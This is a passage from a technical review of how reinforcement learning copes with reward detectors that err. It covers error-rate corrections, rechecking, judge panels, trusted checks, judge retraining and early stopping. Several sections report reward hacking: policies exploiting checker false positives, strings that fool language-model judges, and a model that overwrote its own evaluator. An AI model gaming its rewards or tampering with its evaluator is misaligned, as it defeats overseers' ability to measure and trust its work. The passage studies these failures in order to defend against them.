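These counts give a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of 0.44, so J is only 0.24. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report far fewer false positives on the same attempts. But the sample has only 18 failures, so even the original FPR could be anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.69.

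A higher threshold rejects some real successes, which are much easier to replace when a video model can generate more attempts than when a real robot has to make them. After two rounds, the average success rate rose from 46% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy that copied only real successes. No run used the plain yes-or-no filter, so the experiment doesn't show how much the threshold contributed.

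The video model can also generate false successes, which the detector would not catch at any threshold. Guo and colleagues replayed recorded movements in the video model and compared the outcomes with the real ones. After training only on expert demonstrations, the model showed 11 of 20 failed interactions as successes. Training on the robot's own attempts, which included many failures, reduced this to 1 of 20.

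Huang and colleagues, whose game agents had earned rewards by falling off cliffs, proposed a stricter reward called BiMI (Binary Mutual Information). An ordinary similarity score gives nearly every attempt some reward, so a failure that scores 0.6 still earns a reward of 0.6. BiMI gives a fixed reward once, and only if the similarity passes a calibrated threshold. It also uses a mutual-information term to keep the agent from overfitting to noisy sources of reward. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, and a signal that appears in almost every attempt reveals little about whether the agent followed a particular instruction.

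Huang and colleagues report that BiMI made learning significantly more efficient in their games, where the errors were natural false positives from similarity scores. With BiMI, the agent probably loses graded hints about partial progress. Neither BiMI's threshold nor the 0.8 threshold can reject a failure that the detector scores as highly as a real success.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

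If a team knows how often its detector errs, it can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two such corrections for random errors. The backward correction starts from the formula for the expected verdict, $\text{FPR} + J\,r^*$, and solves it for the true outcome $r^*$:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid r^*] = r^*.$$

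If a detector accepts 90% of real successes (a TPR of 0.9) and 20% of failures (an FPR of 0.2), an accepted attempt scores 1.14 and a rejected one scores −0.29. A real success then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a failure averages 0.

The average is right, but individual scores become noisier as J shrinks. Dividing by J multiplies the variance by $1/J^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r \mid r^*) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde r \mid r^*)}{J^2}.$$

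The table shows the corrected scores when the detector flips verdicts at random.

| Verdicts flipped | J | Score if accepted | Score if rejected | Variance for a given outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.0 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 25 |

The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the TPR. It gives each attempt the weight $w = \tilde r - \text{TPR}$, so with a TPR of 0.9 an accepted attempt gets +0.1 and a rejected one −0.9. A real success has an average weight of TPR − TPR = 0, and a failure has an average weight of FPR − TPR = −J. Write $g$ for the change that would make an attempt more likely. The average of $g$ over the policy's own attempts is zero, because the probabilities of all possible attempts always add up to 1. The average update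 is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,g] = -J\,\mathbb{E}[(1-r^*)\,g] = J\,\mathbb{E}[r^* g],$$

which is $J$ times the update that a perfect detector would produce.

Uncorrected verdicts produce the same average update, though, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change that average. Under random errors, the backward correction only makes the steps larger, and the forward correction only changes the baseline. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. Dividing by J enlarges the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it can't recover the information the errors destroyed.

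Ordinary GRPO would also cancel both corrections, because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and pass the corrected scores directly to the update. Their comparisons with uncorrected GRPO may thus reflect the missing normalisation as well as the correction.

In the main experiments with injected errors, the false positive rate was 0.1 and the true positive rate was 0.8. Across six mathematics benchmarks, both corrections beat uncorrected training on average and came close to training with correct rewards. The forward correction worked about equally well when Cai and colleagues gave it a somewhat wrong error rate, as expected if the rate only sets a baseline. The backward correction got worse when they overestimated the error rates, because overestimates make the steps too large.

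In a harder test, the checker's errors depended on the answer's format. It accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. J was positive for every format (0.75 or 0.35), so the theory of random errors doesn't explain why uncorrected training lowered the score. Something else in the setup may have lowered it, so the gap of about 14 points between corrected and uncorrected training may overstate the benefit of the correction.

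### Estimating the error rate during training

Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate of real verifiers throughout training. A rule checker judged every answer, and a small language model rechecked a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose the rule accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and the model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejections. If it overturns 6 of those 60, about 60 of the 600 rejected answers were probably correct, and the estimated false-negative rate is 60/460, or 13%. This assumes that everything the rule accepted was correct.

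The table gives average first-attempt accuracy on the six benchmarks. "Appeals" means the small model could overturn rejections, with no correction to the update.

| Model | Before training | Rule checker | Language-model judge | Rule with appeals | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
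| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule checker alone, a much smaller gain than in the format test. Using the language model as the only judge gave worse results than the rule checker for all four models and left Llama below its starting point.

El Mansouri and colleagues also correct for known error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, this method gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with real reward models, but it first required estimating the error rates on a labelled calibration set.

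Both groups assume that all failures are equally likely to pass and all successes are equally likely to be rejected. Zhu and Kang's training labels, which came from the model's own wrong answers, break that assumption. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on these labels even with the true error rates. J can be negative on such problems, in which case the update would have to change sign. A correction based on average rates can't do that, because it treats every accepted answer alike. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

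### A second opinion on rejected answers

Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so rechecking only the rejections makes sense. TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks them during training. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. A similar checker that combines rules with a model raised accuracy by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

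Rechecking rejections can't remove a false positive, and it can add some. If the two checkers' errors are independent, the combined rates are

$$\text{TPR} = 1-(1-\text{TPR}_1)(1-\text{TPR}_2), \qquad \text{FPR} = 1-(1-\text{FPR}_1)(1-\text{FPR}_2).$$

The rule checker that made no false positives on MATH-500 had a TPR of 0.896, and the language-model verifier tested on the same problems had a TPR of 0.838 and an FPR of 0.336. If the verifier rechecked every answer the rule checker rejected, the combined TPR would be 0.98, but the FPR would be 0.34, and J would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. Cai and colleagues used a different verifier, TinyV, for their rechecks, and its false-positive rate is unreported. Extra false positives may be why appeals alone did worse than the plain rule checker for three of the four models in the table.

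When a detector accepts too many failed attempts, as many robot detectors do, the second check should be applied to the attempts it accepts. Suppose two independent detectors each have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and an attempt counts as a success only if both accept it. The TPR falls to 0.81, but the FPR falls to 0.04. If 10% of attempts succeed, precision rises from 33% to 69%.

Letting a judge reason for longer before its verdict also improves accuracy, but only slightly. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for computer-use agents, found that this added 2.8 percentage points of accuracy for the weakest judge and 0.4 for the strongest. On OSWorld, a separate set of computer tasks, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. For attempts longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 and the false positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37, because the last five screenshots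 can't confirm that the agent completed a long task. An extra check of the files or settings that the agent was supposed to change might provide the missing evidence, which longer reasoning can't.

### Why a panel of judges adds little

A majority vote helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If nine judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. If 15 of those 20 percentage points come from cases that every judge gets wrong, the majority is still wrong about 15% of the time.

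Real judges seem closer to the second case. The nine judges mentioned earlier, which together were worth only about two, come from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi cite. A standard formula for equally correlated votes shows why a larger panel wouldn't help much. If $n$ votes have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

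independent votes. Nine votes worth two imply a correlation of about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

In Kohli's study, smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. CARE, another method, is designed to account for influences that the judges share. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two phrases that reliably fool language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi note that neither study trained a policy with its panel. A panel also multiplies the cost of every verdict, so spending the money on a rule check, a force sensor or a person may be better than adding a ninth language model.

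### Trusted checks on part of the data

When an accurate check takes too many resources to run at every training step, a team can run it at some of them. Egashira and colleagues tried this against the tricks they had planted in an arithmetic checker. Gupta and Joshi report that with a perfect checker every 10 steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse took a perfect checker every 2 steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the word or pattern that the faulty checker accepted.

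If a fraction $q$ of the steps use a perfect checker and the rest use the faulty one, a trick that the faulty checker always accepts earns an average reward of $1-q$, while a real success always earns 1. With $q = 0.1$, the trick earns 0.9, only slightly less than a real success. With $q = 0.5$, it earns 0.5, the same as in the earlier runs where the checker accepted "python" half the time and the models didn't exploit it.

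Even a perfect checker can fail to correct the policy if it is used too late. If every answer in a group uses the trick and fails, the checker rejects them all, and the equal scores give GRPO no training signal. This could explain why a harmful trick requires more frequent checks than one that leaves the policy able to do the task. The trigger may persist because neither checker penalizes a correct answer that contains it.

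Checking this often is practical for arithmetic, where a program can verify the answers. In a run of 500 steps with 256 answers each, using a perfect checker every 10 steps means judging 12,800 answers, and using it every 2 steps means judging 64,000. People couldn't realistically label that many robot attempts.

A small number of correct labels can help more when researchers choose carefully which problems to label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied models that train on their own majority answers. It reports that correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random. Targeting helps because a label reverses the direction of learning on a problem where the majority answer is wrong, but changes little where that answer is already right.

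Another project saved effort by checking only the majority answer to each problem with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The resulting models scored about the same as those trained on true answers when averaged over nine benchmarks (35.40 against 35.56 in one case). The check's precision was only 84.5%, because another model first had to translate each answer into a formal statement.

A team can also repair the tests before training starts. Zhang's audit of leaky programming tests sampled 16 programs per task to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives. But those errors had barely affected the trained models, so this repair would probably have improved the reported reward more than the agent.

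### Retraining the detector with human help

A detector that stops working as the policy changes needs new examples. In *Verifine*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected them when training stalled. Their policy looks at a driving scene, explains what matters in it and plans a path. A large vision-language model, Claude Opus 5, scores this reasoning against a written list of criteria, such as whether the planned action is safe and whether the explanation refers to visible things. A smaller model learns to imitate those scores and supplies the rewards for GRPO, because it takes 0.07 seconds per sample, compared with about 21 for the large model.

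Every 150 training steps, a separate, fixed judge uses reference explanations to score the policy on 2,134 human-checked scenes. The system checks for two signs of trouble. The first is stalled progress, meaning that the average of the last four changes in this score is small. The second is a large gap (threshold 0.5) between the change in the training judge's reward and the change in the fixed judge's score.

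Once the trigger fires, an agent selects the latest policy's cases where the judge's scores are uncertain, inconsistent or especially important. People score these cases, and the agent rewrites the details of the criteria to match their scores. It keeps a revision only if the judge's agreement with people improves on the new cases without falling substantially on the old ones. People can also change their own scores if discussion shows they missed something. The first calibration used 433 cases, and the second added 179 harder ones.

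The first judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on the first test set but only 0.07 on the harder one, which included scenes where a pedestrian steps into the lane. After the second calibration, the correlation on the harder set was 0.74.

Each version of the judge trained a new policy from the same starting point, so the results don't reflect longer training. The second column of the table uses the same random choice of scenes throughout, which isolates the judge's effect as a source of reward. In the third column, the judge also helped choose the training scenes.

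| Source of reward | Score with random scenes | Score with scenes chosen by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 60.56 | 60.56 |
| First judge | 58.71 | 67.30 |
| Second judge | 65.32 | 70.59 |
| Third judge | 68.53 | 71.61 |

With random scenes, the first judge made the policy slightly worse, while the third improved it by 8 points. This is good evidence that retraining the judge helped, but the fixed judge that produced these scores is also a learned model, trained on labels from language models that applied similar criteria. Its scores have a 0.82 correlation with human scores, but it may miss some of the same errors as the judges it compares.

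The method also helped when the judge only selected demonstrations for the policy to copy. In a robot-navigation task that used the judge this way, the policy's score rose from 68.09 to 77.59.

Retraining can also target a known trick. In the experiments where a language-model judge caused half of the runs to collapse, researchers fine-tuned the judge on the strings that had fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and that the retraining prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The retraining covered tricks the researchers already knew, so others might emerge in a longer run or with a different policy.

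### Stopping before the damage grows

A stopping rule limits the harm from a detector that the team hasn't managed to fix. The team holds out some tasks from training and regularly has a person or a trusted program measure the policy's true success on them. If several checks in a row bring no new best result, the team stops training and keeps the best version of the policy. Zhou, Luo and colleagues monitor training in a similar way, but they use scores from a learned judge and respond to a stall with a better detector.

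Stopping training early can prevent losses, but it can't provide the gains from training with a better detector. For the policy that Plesner and colleagues trained with their smaller judge, stopping at the peak would have saved about 5 points, while switching to the larger judge added another 17.

The checks also need enough trials. If a robot succeeds about 60% of the time and each check has 100 independent trials, two checks can differ by about 14 points through chance alone. With 1,000 trials each, that difference falls to about 4 points. Picking the version with the best score also tends to overstate its success rate. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 60%, the best of them will score about 67% on average in tests of 100 trials, so the final figure should come from a separate set of tasks.

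How long to wait before stopping training depends on the kind of error. Once an agent mostly exploits a false positive, waiting longer only does more damage. But the models whose checker rejected every answer in English improved only after a long delay, and a rule that stopped training early would have prevented that improvement. Comparing the acceptance rate with true success, as described earlier, can help tell these cases apart.

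When ground truth is impractical to check regularly, a team can look for signs of exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that searched coding attempts for reward hacking. Comparing ten attempts raised its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of cases found, from 0.45 to 0.63, but it still missed most of the subtler hacks. Another method finds a pattern in the policy's internal activity that accompanies a shortcut and gives less credit to attempts that show it. For one small model that could overwrite its own evaluator, this cut the hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, and real success rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the policy's internals, and the researchers tested it on only one exploit.

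### Combinations that remain untested

Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of the studies they reviewed tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

No experiment has tested either correction for known error rates against an exploitable false positive. Both would probably fail alone, because their formulas give an accepted trick exactly the same corrected score as an accepted success. Occasional trusted checks could distinguish tricks from successes and keep the estimated error rates up to date. No experiment described here combines such checks with either correction.

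For robots, combining a strict threshold with human labels on a sample of the accepted attempts is promising. The labels would measure the detector's precision and provide new failures for retraining. But retraining can shift a detector's scores, so a threshold of 0.8 might be strict in one round and lenient in the next. Guo and colleagues updated their detector only in the first of two rounds, so their results don't show how often a team would have to recalibrate the threshold over many rounds.
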